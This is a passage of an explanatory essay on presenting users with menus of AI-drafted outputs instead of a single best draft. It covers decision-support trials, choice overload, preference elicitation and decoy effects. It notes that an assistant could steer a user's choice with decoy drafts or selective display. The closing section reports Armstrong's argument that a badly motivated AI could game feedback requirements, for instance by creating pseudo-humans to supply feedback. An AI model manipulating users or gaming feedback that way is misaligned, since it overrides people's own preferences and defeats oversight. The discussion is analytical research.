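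People didn't value the longer lists much more. After the task, Zhang and colleagues asked participants how much of their earnings they would pay for the same help again. The averages were $1.70 for one suggestion, $1.84 for ten and $1.78 for a set. People with ten suggestions or a set also took slightly longer to do the task.

### Requiring people to choose from the list

In these two trials, people could ignore the list. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested whether allowing this makes people more accurate. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, who sorted 1,200 distorted photographs into 16 categories. People were right 76.0% of the time on their own, and the classifier 84.8%. In a strict version of the system, people had to pick from the list, while in a lenient version they could also pick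 "Other" and give a different label. People were more accurate with the strict version at every competitive cutoff.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain this by comparing two kinds of case in the lenient version. People seldom found the right label when the set left it out, and they more often answered wrongly when the set contained it. But the second count includes people who picked a wrong label from the set, so it doesn't isolate the harm done by the "Other" option.

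The researchers also showed people the same photographs with sets of different lengths. When the set contained the right label, people were more accurate with shorter sets, though length made little difference for easy photographs. Someone who always recognized the right label would do equally well with any of these sets, so this is direct evidence that extra options cause mistakes.

A strict system can also leave someone worse off than having no system. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, count a case as harmful if the person would have been right alone but is wrong with the set. Suppose sets leave out the right label 5% of the time and people alone are right 76% of the time. If the two were independent, leaving out the label would harm people in 3.8% of cases. The researchers' method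 keeps the rate of harm below a limit the designer chooses, but relies on an assumption about people's choices that no experiment can verify. In data from two studies with people, they found a trade-off between reducing harm and increasing accuracy.

The closest test of offering several outputs instead of the single best one used a firefighting game. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played 16,000 games on a map of 100 forest tiles. At each step the player put out the fire on one tile. An AI agent scored every burning tile from 0 to 1, and the system let the player choose only among tiles that scored close to the best. The parameter ε set how close the scores had to be, from 0, which left the player essentially no choice, to 1, which allowed any burning tile.

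With ε at about 0.1, players did 29.65% better than people without the system and 2.31% better than the agent playing alone. The score is based on the number of tiles that catch fire, so roughly 30% and 2% fewer tiles did. The comparison needs no extra generation, because the agent scores all the tiles anyway. But the 2.31% gain may be slightly too high because it comes from the best of many settings, and it doesn't account for the players' time.

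The agent was much better than people playing alone, yet their choices still improved its results. This is surprising because Donahue and colleagues showed theoretically that a more accurate system benefits from a less accurate person only if the two are almost equal. The likely reason for the difference is that the system in their model always shows the same number of options, while this agent gave players a choice only when it rated tiles almost equally. A mistake then usually did little harm, and the player might notice something that the agent had not accounted for.

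A letter-writing assistant could use the same rule and show a second letter only when its score is close to the first. But like a top-k list, it would show the two compromises, C and D, and leave out the warm and plain letters.

### People whom the classifier serves badly

*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* reports a 2024 trial that measured who gained from the lists. In it, 600 people identified workers' occupations from photographs, occupations from written biographies, or emotions from recordings of speech. They could choose any label. With ordinary conformal sets, the odds of a right answer rose by 34% for photographs of younger people but only 8% for photographs of older people, and the classifier was less accurate for that older group.

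Inequality between groups grew in all three tasks when the sets were made to contain the right label equally often for every group. This apparent remedy requires the system to give longer sets to the groups that are harder for it to label. In the photograph task, the largest difference between groups in average set length grew from 0.75 labels to 3.16. The odds of a right answer were then 37% higher for younger people than with no help and 9% lower for older people, though the decrease was not statistically significant.

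The same thing could happen with menus. If a system predicts some users' tastes poorly, it could give them more options to make it likely that at least one is good. Those users would then have the hardest choices, and their mistakes would undo some of the benefit. Asking them a few more questions might serve them better than a longer menu.

### From right answers to taste

A woman choosing between two letters to her brother has the advantage of judging by her own taste, but she gets less feedback than participants did in the trial by Cresswell and colleagues. The participants practised on 20 examples and saw the correct answer after every choice, so they could learn when to trust the list. She may never find out how her brother would have reacted to the letter she didn't send.

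The main argument for a strict list also does not apply when the choice is a matter of taste. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez could show that people did better without the "Other" option because the correct labels were known. If the woman rejects every letter, there is no correct answer to show that she was wrong.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way for a person to use a set is underdefined, even where a right answer exists. If a system labels a picture with the set "dog" and "cat", the two could be equally likely, or "dog" could be three times as likely. Someone with their own opinion about the picture would need to know which. The woman choosing between letters can read and judge them directly, so she depends less on the system's probabilities.

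These trials provide little evidence about the effect of display order because neither randomised it. Cresswell and colleagues did not tell participants how the classifier ranked the labels, whereas Zhang and colleagues listed them from most to least probable. Of the 26 people shown sets who said they trusted the predictions, half said they concentrated on the top ones, which is consistent with anchoring.

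Research on writing with language models is closer to the case of the letters. In *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition Behaviour of Native and Non-Native English Writers*, Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021) had 156 people write emails with zero, one, three or six suggested phrases on screen at a time. Multiple suggestions helped people find ideas but made writing less efficient, and non-native speakers benefited more from them. The suggestions were short phrases from GPT-2, a much weaker model than today's. Reading several whole letters takes longer, but the writer chooses only once.

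None of these experiments compares a menu built from a reward posterior with the single best output when both take the same compute to generate. A fair trial would generate one pool of drafts for each request and randomly assign people to receive the draft with the highest expected utility, the top few drafts by score, or the menu with the highest EUS. Everyone should be free to edit or reject what they get, since part of the gain in Zhang and colleagues' trial came from overriding a single suggestion. The trial would also have to record reading time and measure quality separately from the person's choice, because treating whatever they pick as the best draft would hide choice noise.

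### Can a choice be too large?

Research on consumer choice deals with taste, and its best-known result is that too many options can make people less likely to buy. In *When Choice is Demotivating*, Iyengar and Lepper (2000) set up a tasting stand in a grocery shop with either 24 or 6 jams. The large display attracted 60% of passers-by and the small one 40%, but only 3% of those who stopped at the large display bought jam, compared with 30% at the small one. Of everyone who passed, about 2% bought jam from the large display and 12% from the small one.

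In another of their experiments, participants picked a chocolate from 6 or from 30, or received one that the experimenter had picked. Those who chose from 6 were the most satisfied. When offered a box of chocolates or cash as payment, 48% of them took the chocolates, compared with 12% of those who chose from 30 and 10% of those with no choice. These results support offering a short menu over both a long one and a single option. However, the experimenter did not pick the single chocolate to suit the participant, whereas a learned reward would be used to pick an output that suits the person.

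Later experiments often failed to find the effect. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 results from 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect of a larger assortment was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12. Results varied widely, with more options hurting in some experiments and helping in others.

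Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), in *Choice Overload*, used 99 results from 7,202 participants to try to explain the variation. They found that four conditions make overload more likely: options that are hard to compare, a difficult task (for example, one with time pressure), uncertainty about one's own preferences, and a goal of making a final choice rather than browsing. Once they took these conditions into account, the effect of assortment size was significant. The two meta-analyses are compatible, because an average effect near zero can include harm under some conditions and benefit under others.

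The dispute has limited bearing on menus of two to five letters. The small assortment in the classic experiments already has six options, so they don't test whether two letters are better than one or five better than three. Many of them also measure whether people buy and how satisfied they feel, rather than whether they pick the option that suits them best. Shoppers also lose little if they leave without choosing a jam, but the woman still has to answer her brother.

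However, the conditions that Chernev and colleagues identify describe her situation. She has to compare whole texts, send one of them, and perhaps work out what she wants to say as she reads. A system is also likely to be most uncertain about her taste when she is uncertain herself. A menu is then most valuable according to EUS, but she may also find it hardest to choose from.

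## Using the choice to improve the learned reward

When the woman picks a letter from a menu, she also gives the system a new comparison. If she never makes mistakes, her pick is at least as good for her as each of the other k − 1 letters, so the system can rule out every utility function that gives any of those letters a higher value than her pick. If she sometimes makes mistakes, those functions only become less probable.

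Suppose the menu contains the warm letter A, the plain letter B and the compromise C. The two accounts of her taste are equally likely, and her choices follow the logistic model with a precision γ of 3. Her pick changes the posterior as follows:

| Letter she picks | Chance if she values warmth | Chance if she values plainness | Probability of warmth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74% | 4% | 95% |
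| B | 4% | 74% | 5% |
| C | 22% | 22% | 50% |

Picking C tells the system nothing about which account is right, because C is equally likely to win under both.

A pick of A also shouldn't count as two separate answers, one for A over B and one for A over C. Multiplying the two Bradley–Terry probabilities would raise the probability of warmth to 99%, which is too high because a single mistake, such as misreading A, could make A win both comparisons.

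### Good options and informative questions

Using a menu to offer her letters she would be happy to send seems to conflict with using it to learn her taste, because the letters that reveal her taste might be bad ones. In machine learning this is the trade-off between exploitation and exploration.

Viappiani and Boutilier put both uses on one scale. They value a set of options as a question by the expected utility of the output that the system would return after hearing the answer (the expected posterior utility, or EPU):

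EPU(S) = Σ P(x) · max EU(y | x)

The sum is over the options x in the set, P(x) is the probability that she picks x, and EU(y | x) is the expected utility of output y after that pick. The maximum is over every output y in the pool. Subtracting the expected utility of the best output before she chooses gives the expected value of information.

In the earlier example of five items and an unknown weight w between 0 and 1, the best single item is worth 0.55. For a chooser who makes no errors, four of the ten possible pairs have these values:

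| Pair | Value as a menu (EUS) | Value as a question (EPU) |
|---|---|---|
| Items 1 and 4 | 0.674 | 0.674 |
| Items 1 and 2 | 0.662 | 0.672 |
| Items 3 and 5 | 0.507 | 0.673 |
| Items 1 and 3 | 0.521 | 0.622 |

Items 3 and 5 are worth less as a menu than the best single item, but they are an excellent question because the answer shows whether w is above or below 0.47. The system can then return item 1 or item 4, neither of which was in the question. Still, no pair is a better question than items 1 and 4, which are also the best menu.

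### Why the best menu is also the best question

Viappiani and Boutilier prove that this always happens when the chooser makes no errors. The proof has three steps:

1. Any set is worth at least as much as a question as it is as a menu. After her answer, the system can return the option she picked, and it may find something better in the pool.
2. For any question, some menu of the same size or smaller is worth at least as much. To build it, take each option in the question and replace it with the output that the system would return if she picked that option. An accurate chooser who sees all these outputs together will do at least as well as she would with the one the system returned.
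3. Let M be the best menu of size k. By step 2, M is worth at least as much as a menu as any question of size k. By step 1, M is worth at least as much as a question as it is as a menu. So no question of size k beats M.

Applied to items 3 and 5, the replacement in step 2 (the step that query iteration repeats) produces items 1 and 4.

The same inequalities show that the two values of M are equal. So once an accurate chooser has picked from the best menu, the system has no better output to offer her. It can use what it learned from her pick only for later letters.

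The result also reduces computation. Calculating a question's value directly requires searching the whole pool again after each possible answer, but calculating EUS does not. The system also doesn't need to invent hypothetical options for its questions, because the best question uses only outputs it could return. Viappiani and Boutilier prove a matching result for worst-case regret.

### What survives when the chooser makes errors

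Under constant error, the best menu of at most k options is still the best question of at most k options. "At most" is needed because step 2 can produce the same output twice, and replacing the duplicate with another option could lower the menu's value.

Under logistic noise the result holds only approximately. The best menu's EUS can fall short of the best question's value by up to the earlier bound on the loss from logistic noise, which is about 0.28/γ for two options. With the five items and γ = 10, items 1 and 4 are still both the best menu and the best question. At γ = 1, the best menu is items 1 and 2, while the best question is items 3 and 4. Asking about items 3 and 4 raises expected utility by 0.020, compared with 0.005 for items 1 and 2. The guarantee is too loose to be useful here, because it allows a shortfall of 0.28, fourteen times the value of the best question.

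### Looking only one step ahead

All these results measure the value of a question as if no others would follow it. A question that is useless by itself can still be useful as the first of several.

Suppose the system assigns a 90% probability to the woman valuing warmth, and her precision is 1. If it asked her to choose between A and B and she picked B, that probability would fall only to 77%, and A would still be the best single letter. Neither answer would change what the system sends, so the question has no one-step value. But if she picked the plainer letter in two such questions, the probability would fall to 55% and the system would switch to the compromise. A system that looks only one step ahead would miss this, because it would have no reason to ask the first question. In the five-item example at γ = 1, five of the ten pairs have no one-step value.

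Planning several questions ahead takes much more computation, since each answer leads to a different next question. In *GUIDE*, Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026) describe a system that interviews people about their preferences, and test it on simulated investors. The system normally picks the question it expects to reduce uncertainty most about how the person ranks the alternatives. They found that this rule can favour types of question that are expected to reduce uncertainty a lot but seldom do, so the system also tracks how well its recent questions worked. For comparisons between two alternatives, it can optionally consider which follow-up question an answer would make possible.

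One-step methods often do well in simulations anyway. Viappiani and Boutilier simulated people looking for a flat among 187 student rentals. When each question offered two flats and the simulated people answered without error, choosing each pair by EUS found the best flat in roughly 10 to 15 questions. With 506 houses and noisy answers, greedy selection got stuck on a house that wasn't the best in a few runs.

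Choosing questions well helps more when the comparison is with showing a top-k list. In a worst-case version of the rental test with three flats per question, their methods needed about 35 questions to prove which flat was best. A top-k list of the three flats with the lowest individual maximum regret needed about 50, and for the first 35 questions it reduced the worst-case regret no faster than showing random flats.

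### The same criterion in Bayesian optimisation

Preferential Bayesian optimisation searches for the design a person likes best by asking for comparisons, usually with a Gaussian process as the model of utility. Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, proposed choosing each pair to maximise the expected utility of the better option. Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *qEUBO*, extended this to any number of options, q:

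qEUBO(x₁, …, x_q) = E[ max( f(x₁), …, f(x_q) ) ]

This is EUS for a chooser who makes no errors, with f for the utility function and q in place of k. Astudillo and colleagues prove that maximising it gives the best one-step question for such a chooser, and they acknowledge Viappiani and Boutilier's earlier result.

qEUBO's main advantage is speed, because it doesn't search the pool again after every possible answer. In the paper's tests, finding a question with qEUBO took 7 to 12 seconds on average. The paper suggests preparing the next question for each possible answer while the person is still considering the current one.

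The criterion ignores errors when choosing a question, though the posterior still allows for them when the system interprets the answer. Suppose the person's choices follow the logistic model with noise λ, which equals 1/γ. Then the question that maximises qEUBO is worth at most

λ · W((q − 1)/e)

less than the best question would be if she made no errors, where W is again the Lambert function. Ignoring errors can still be costly. *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (2025) tested a variant called IEUBO, which mostly did better than the pairwise version of qEUBO when answers were noisy. Without noise, the original did as well or occasionally better.

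Astudillo and colleagues also prove that repeated questions lead to the best output when there are finitely many options and the system shows two at a time. The proof requires, among other conditions, that the person's probability of picking the better option exceeds one half by at least a fixed margin. The expected regret of the system's single best output then shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of questions.

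A popular alternative, qEI, can fail to find the best option. It scores a question only by how much its options might improve on the estimated utility of the current favourite, so including the favourite adds little to the score. In one counterexample, the current favourite has a known utility of 0, and two rivals are either both better or both worse than it. Under qEI, the person keeps comparing the two rivals, and the answers never show whether either beats the favourite. A system that offers new kinds of letter has the same problem if it never shows them beside the kind it already sends.

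### Four options instead of two

Astudillo and colleagues compared qEUBO with other methods on six simulated problems. Three were standard mathematical test functions, and the others concerned car design, preferences among 100 kinds of sushi, and an animation of fire. For the animation, they collected 100 human judgements about which of two versions looked more like fire, then treated a model fitted to them as the true utility. Each run began with random questions, and the method then chose 150 more.

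With two options per question, qEUBO did best on every problem except car design. With four options, it did best on all six problems, and regret fell in fewer questions than with two. Going from four options to six brought a smaller and less consistent improvement. Astudillo and colleagues contrast these results with earlier work by Siivola and colleagues, which found only a marginal benefit from showing more than two options.

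These results measure the number of questions, not the time people need to answer them. A pick from four options gives at most as much information as two picks from pairs, and the person reads four options either way, so offering more options at once may reduce the number of rounds without reducing the amount of reading. The simulated person was also equally precise regardless of the number of options, as in Savage and del Rio Chanona's tests. However, *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) warns that ranking more items can increase people's workload and lead them to make worse decisions.

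### Recent applications

The criterion is now common in preferential Bayesian optimisation. *Constrained Preferential Bayesian Optimization and Its Application in Banner Ad Design* (2025) builds on the pairwise version to design advertisements. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026) also uses the criterion, and compares generating two new options with generating one and pairing it with either the latest design or the best one so far.

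qEUBO's advantage over simpler ways of asking can be small. *LILO* (2025), which is mainly about optimisation with feedback in words, also compares methods that use only preferences. All of them started with a score of 0.45. By the eighth trial, qEUBO had reached 0.844, BALD (which seeks the most informative comparisons) 0.836, and random comparisons 0.828. By the sixteenth, qEUBO and BALD had both reached 0.939 and random comparisons 0.919, so choosing comparisons at random was enough to get most of the improvement.

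Pairwise picks can also help someone choose a language model. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake, 2026) presents a system that sends a user's prompt to two models, asks which response is better, and repeats this until it settles on one model for the user. It selects the two models by scoring each one separately, rather than using qEUBO. Each score is the model's estimated utility plus a bonus for uncertainty, adjusted for price and any comments from the user, and the system shows the two highest-scoring models. These could be nearly identical, though an optional penalty on recently shown models reduces repetition.

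The first test used 25 OpenAI models and 20 simulated users, each played by a language model with five to nine hidden requirements. The method found a suitable model for all 20 users, after an average of 1 to 2.4 rounds depending on the type of user, and each search cost between 3.5 and 7 cents. For one type of user, 10 of the 25 models counted as suitable, which made success in the first round likely. Without the written comments, the method still always succeeded but took 1.6 to 4.2 rounds on average. In another test, on 17 models from several providers, it again succeeded every time. A simpler method that mixes random tries with the current favourite succeeded 80% of the time, and a method based on the LMArena website 20%.

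Nguyen and colleagues then ran studies with 51 people who didn't know which models or selection methods they were using. The system found cheaper models than the LMArena-style method, which ignores price, and people rated them about as good or better. Its advantage was greatest when people had no explicit list of requirements. When they had two to four stated requirements and could read the models' specifications, the system offered little benefit besides the savings.

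### Misreading the menu

A person's choice is evidence only about the options they considered. If the system assumes a different set of options, an error known as choice set misspecification, it can learn the wrong reward. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because he didn't notice the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes he saw both will infer that he likes flashy packets, high prices and fewer peanuts.

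Suppose the assistant shows the woman A and C, and she picks C. With γ = 3, the probability that she values plainness should rise from 50% to 79%. If the system wrongly assumes that it also offered her B, the probability stays at 50%, because someone who values plainness would probably have picked B.

Other mistakes can make the system learn the opposite of her preference. Suppose she likes plain letters but sees only two warm ones, and picks the less warm of them. If the system records that she chose that letter over a plain one, it will infer that she prefers warmth.

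Freedman and colleagues used a simulation to measure the damage when a robot is wrong about which options a person had. The robot learned from routes that a person demonstrated on four maps. They ran 24 trials for each kind of mistake and compared the robot with one that knew the person's real options. The average regret was 0.23 when the robot's assumed set included all the real options plus a better one that the person lacked. It was 2.06, with a worst case of 24.7, when the sets only partly overlapped and the best option was again one that the person lacked. The median was 0 for every kind of mistake, so a few severe cases produced these averages.

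Freedman and colleagues prove that mistaking one set of options for another causes zero expected regret if the person would pick the same thing from either set and each set is equally likely to be the real one. They suggest assuming too many options when in doubt, since this makes the worst kind of mistake less likely.

That advice suits demonstrations, where nobody can list everything the person might have done. A system that displays a menu can record what it displayed, so it shouldn't add options the person never saw. But it may not know which of the displayed options she read. If she sends the first acceptable letter without opening the rest, her choice doesn't show that she prefers it to the unread letters. Recording which letters she opened would help.

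Like any comparison, a pick doesn't show whether the chosen letter is good in absolute terms. A button for rejecting all the letters would give the system some evidence about this. The system could treat "none of these" as one more option, with the value the woman expects from writing the letter herself.

### When to stop showing menus

A menu adds less as the posterior narrows. Suppose the woman picks A over B and later has to refuse a loan to a cousin, with the same kinds of letter available. At γ = 3, her first pick raises the probability that she values warmth to 95%, so sending her a warm letter has an expected utility of 0.95. A second menu of a warm and a plain letter has the same expected utility, because she picks correctly 95% of the time, so the single letter is better once we count the effort of reading. If she had picked a warm letter twice, the probability would be 99.8%, and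 a third menu would lower her expected utility even if reading took no effort.

In this example, one pick is enough at any precision, because it makes the system exactly as confident as she is accurate. Real tastes have more than one dimension, so settling how warm the letter should be leaves open whether she wants to mention the family. The next menu could offer two warm letters, only one of which mentions the family. The system should therefore first stop varying the features her picks have settled, and offer a single output only when no remaining difference is worth her time.

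Tiwari and colleagues' system instead stops asking when its uncertainty about the person's ranking has stayed low for several rounds. It then gives one recommendation, together with the runner-up and a measure of confidence based on the gap between them. Uncertainty about the ranking can be misleading, though, because two almost equally good letters may keep changing places even when their order makes no important difference. The expected gain from another menu, minus the effort of reading it, is closer to what matters to the person.

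Asking questions until the system is certain which option is best takes too long. In Viappiani and Boutilier's rental test with three flats per question, the system was already recommending the best flat after about 25 questions, ten before it could prove that no other flat was better. They favour letting the user decide at each round whether to accept the current recommendation or answer more questions.

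There are also reasons to keep offering some menus. If the posterior leaves out the woman's real taste, such as a wish to ask after the children, her picks between warm and plain letters will still make the system more confident about warmth. She may also want different letters for her brother and her cousin, or her taste may change over time, perhaps because of the choices themselves. An occasional menu that includes something outside the system's usual range could reveal such errors. A button for requesting alternatives would let her get a menu whenever the single letter seems wrong.

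## When the other options change which one looks best

EUS assumes that a letter is worth the same to the woman regardless of what else the assistant shows. The logistic model of choice also assumes what economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means the odds of picking one option over another don't depend on the other options shown. If she picks A three times as often as C when she sees only those two, she should still do so after the assistant adds D. Adding D can make her pick A and C less often, but only by the same proportion.

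A weaker condition, regularity, requires that adding an option never raises the chance of picking one that was already there. People have broken both conditions in experiments.

### Near-duplicates

Suppose half of a group would pick a warm letter over a plain one, and the assistant adds a second warm letter that differs from the first only by a comma. About half the group will probably still pick the plain letter, and the rest will split between the two warm ones. But if the group likes all three letters equally, the logistic model predicts that a third will pick each. A new option tends to take most of its picks from the options it resembles, which is called the similarity effect.

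The logistic model can therefore make padding a menu with copies look worthwhile. Suppose the assistant is 70% sure that the woman values warmth, and her precision γ is 1. Sending A alone is worth 0.70, and a menu of A and B is worth 0.73. Under the logistic model, adding a copy of A raises the menu's value to 0.76, because she is more likely to pick a warm letter when there are two of them, and she probably values warmth. If the two copies instead split the picks that A would have received on its own, the value stays at 0.73 and she has an extra letter to read.

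### Decoys

A similar option that is clearly worse can have the opposite effect. In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera film and television sets. Each option had two attributes. One beer, the target, cost $1.80 for a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50, while its competitor cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. Some students also saw a decoy that cost $1.80 and had a rating of 40. The decoy is clearly worse than the target, which has a higher rating at the same price, but not clearly worse than the competitor, which costs more.

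Adding a decoy raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average, although only 2% of choices went to the decoy. For one car, the target's share rose from 44% to 66%. This increase is called the attraction effect, and it violates regularity. Decoys that were worse on the attribute where the target was already weak, like the beer with a rating of 40, raised the target's share by 13 points. Decoys that were worse only on the target's strong attribute raised it by 4 points.

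One explanation is that people compare options in pairs and pay most attention to pairs that are easy to compare. To see how this can reverse a pick, suppose the woman marks three letters for warmth and plainness, and her utility is the total:

| Letter | Warmth | Plainness | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (warm) | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| C (compromise) | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| D (clumsier compromise) | 5 | 5 | 10 |

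Offered only A and C, she picks A, which is ahead by 1 point of utility. D is worse than C on both marks but plainer than A, so it is a decoy for C. Suppose D is added and she judges each letter by summing its margins over the other two. A scores 1 + 3 = 4 and C scores −1 + 2 = 1, so A still wins. But C and D are so alike that she notices the difference between them more. If she gives that comparison three times the weight of the others, C scores −1 + 3 × 2 = 5 against 4 for A. She then picks C and loses a point of utility, although neither A nor C has changed.

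### Compromises

A third option can change which one looks best even if it isn't inferior. *Choice Based on Reasons* (Simonson, 1989) predicted that people who are unsure how to weigh two attributes would favour a middle option because it is easier to justify. In a study of 372 students, an option's share averaged 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle of the set than when it was at an end. For example, a calculator with 16 functions and a 3% chance of needing repair had a 48% share as the middle option and 26% otherwise. The difference was statistically significant in nine of the 11 cases.

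An option can change which of the others people choose, even if nobody can choose it. Simonson described three calculator batteries to some students and told them that one was unavailable. One of the other two got 66% of the choices when the unavailable battery made it the middle option, and 40% when its rival was the middle option instead. An assistant could influence the woman's choice in the same way by showing her a draft it won't let her send.

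An option's middle position may not fully explain why people choose it. *Extremeness Aversion and Attribute Balance Effects in Choice* (2004) questions whether people avoid extreme options only because of how the options compare with each other.

### How well the attraction effect replicates

The early experiments described products with a few numbers, which makes it easy to notice that one option beats another. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) ran 38 studies to test whether the attraction effect survives in more realistic settings. When numbers described every attribute, decoys produced a significant effect in four of five tests. They produced no significant effect in 27 tests where people could see, taste or touch at least one attribute, or read about it without a number.

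Frederick and colleagues offered people a safe gamble and a riskier one. When the chance of winning was given as a number, adding a decoy raised the share of people choosing the riskier gamble from 14% to 28%. When a shaded wheel showed the same chance, the share rose only from 24% to 26%. In another study, people tasted cherry and grape drinks, and adding a watery grape drink lowered the share choosing normal grape from 53% to 39%. The researchers call this a repulsion effect, though the drop was not quite statistically significant.

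*More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) reports 91 attempts to produce the effect, of which only 11 succeeded reliably. The effect was much smaller when the options were described in words or shown as pictures. *A Zero Attraction Effect in Naturalistic Choice* (Trendl, Stewart and Mullett, 2020) reports no effect when the options were films that people knew by title.

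Later work found that pictures don't always remove the attraction effect. *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* (Brendl, Atasoy and Samson, 2023) distinguishes pictures that show quantities from pictures that show qualities such as colour or shape. In one experiment, people chose between large and small bottles of olive oil from a photograph. Adding a decoy, a large bottle that was only partly full, raised the share of the target, the full large bottle, from 42.5% to 69.9%. When pictures showed qualities, decoys reduced the target's share, possibly because people put the target and decoy in one category and the bad example lowers their opinion of the good one.

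Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) fixed their methods in advance and tested 2,293 people on six products in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*. The target got 62% of the non-decoy choices with numbers and 58% with bar graphs, compared with the 50% expected if there were no effect. The effect was significant in 23 of 24 display conditions. All of these displays presented quantities, so the result doesn't conflict with the failures to find the effect with drinks and films.

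The effect seems to be small in shops. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, analysed 3.6 million wine purchases from a British supermarket chain. They compared pairs of popular wines, one cheaper and the other better rated, in shops that stocked different alternatives. When one wine in the pair was both cheaper and better rated than the average of the alternatives, preference shifted towards it by roughly 1%. This is only an indirect test of decoys, because the average isn't a wine that shoppers could buy.

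Letters differ in wording and tone, so they are more like the drinks and films than the beers with quality ratings. A clumsy compromise might not change the woman's opinion of the better compromise, or it might put her off compromises altogether. But an assistant that labelled its drafts "warmth 6/10, directness 6/10" would recreate the conditions in which decoys work best.

### Why pairwise data can't predict every menu

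Decoys also cause problems when fitting a reward. Suppose the woman never picks D over C, but sometimes picks D over A and sometimes A over C. Huber and colleagues point out that no single utility scale can represent these answers. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, D has zero chance of being picked over C only if the gap between them is infinite. But the gaps between D and A and between A and C must be finite, so the gap between D and C must be finite too.

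Even a reward that fits every pair perfectly can fail on a menu of three. One way to allow for context is to let each option's appeal depend on the others shown:

v(x, S) = u(x) + Σ c(x, y)

Here u(x) is the option's own utility, the sum runs over the other options y on the menu S, and c(x, y) is how much the presence of y helps or hurts x. The chance of a pick then follows the logistic formula with v in place of γu. When the menu is just A and C, the log of the odds between them is

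u(A) − u(C) + c(A, C) − c(C, A)

Pairwise answers reveal only this total. When the assistant adds D to the menu, the log odds change by c(A, D) − c(C, D), and no number of pairwise answers can separate those two terms from the utilities. To separate them, the system has to observe picks from menus of three or more. A pool of 100 drafts has 9,900 such terms, so in practice a model must estimate them from a few features that many menus share.

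Simonson fitted a simple model of this kind with a term for options that dominate another, and separately with a term for options in the middle. When students expected their choices to stay private, the dominance term was 1.17, which multiplies an option's odds of being chosen by about 3.2. The middle-position term was 0.63, which multiplies the odds by about 1.9. Both were far too large to be due to chance, but he estimated them from the same choices the model explains, so they don't show how well it would predict new ones.

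Hasan and colleagues describe a more detailed model, the Multiattribute Linear Ballistic Accumulator. It adds up pairwise comparisons and gives more weight to those between similar options, as in the worked example. Such models take numerical attributes as inputs and, unless modified, don't predict how the display affects choice. Letters have no agreed attribute values, so a system would first have to infer those values.

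How much a context-dependent model improves prediction depends on the setting. In the experiment by Hasan and colleagues, a model that accounted for which of two otherwise equally popular options the decoy favours would correctly predict about 60% of picks between them, instead of 50%. With effects as small as those in the wine data, the improvement would be around one percentage point. Castillo (2017), in *The attraction effect and its explanations*, also found large differences between people in choices between gambles, so a model fitted to the average person may predict an individual's choices badly.

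### What this does to menus

A list of the highest-scoring drafts can easily contain a decoy. In the original example with four letters, the three drafts with the highest expected utility are C, D and either A or B. D is a slightly worse copy of C, so the list could push the woman towards C if she reacts to the drafts as the students did to the beers.

Maximising EUS for an error-free chooser avoids this with two letters, since the best pair is A and B. It doesn't help with three, because once A and B are on the menu, no other letter from this pool changes the menu's EUS. Maximising EUS therefore doesn't determine which letter to add third. Adding C creates a compromise. Under the logistic model at γ = 3, she picks C 22% of the time and the menu's value is 0.87. Including Simonson's middle-position term raises her chance of picking C to 35% and lowers the menu's value to 0.83, compared with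 0.95 for A and B alone.

A system that ignores context can also draw the wrong conclusion from her pick. If she picks C from a menu of A and C, the probability that she values plainness should rise from 50% to 79%. If the menu also included D, and D gave C the advantage that Simonson measured for a dominating option, the probability should rise only to 66%, even if she would never have picked D.

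Modelling context effects would correct these mistakes, but it would also let the system exploit the effects. In the earlier case, the assistant is 70% sure that she values warmth, her precision is 1, and the menu of A and B is worth 0.73. Adding a clumsy copy of A that she would never send, with the same advantage for A, raises the calculated value to 0.77, so a system that maximises EUS would add this decoy. If she in fact values plainness, the decoy lowers her chance of picking the right letter from 73% to 46%. The system would be using the menu to impose its guess about her taste, when the menu was meant to let her correct that guess. A safer design would use the context model to interpret her picks but not to choose what she sees.

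A system can steer the woman's choice without decoys by selecting which drafts she sees. If 100 drafts are acceptable and it shows her five, it has narrowed the options by a factor of 20 before she narrows them by a factor of five. She chooses freely among those five, but a system biased toward short letters, or letters that mention a particular bank, could show her only those.

### An AI that asks people what they prefer

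In the post *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?*, Stuart Armstrong describes a disagreement with Rohin Shah, a fellow AI safety researcher, about whether asking people is enough to keep a much more powerful AI aligned with what they want. On his account, Shah thinks the AI only needs to be well-motivated, ask people what they prefer, and present the options and their consequences informatively. It doesn't need to work out how human values extend to new situations. If the answer would depend on how the AI phrases the question, the AI should ask people how they would like it to ask.

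Armstrong accepts that this could be powerful but argues that nearly everything depends on the AI being "well-motivated". A hostile AI could follow the rules while defeating their purpose. An AI that cared only about satisfying the feedback requirement could fill the universe with pseudo-humans who give it feedback.

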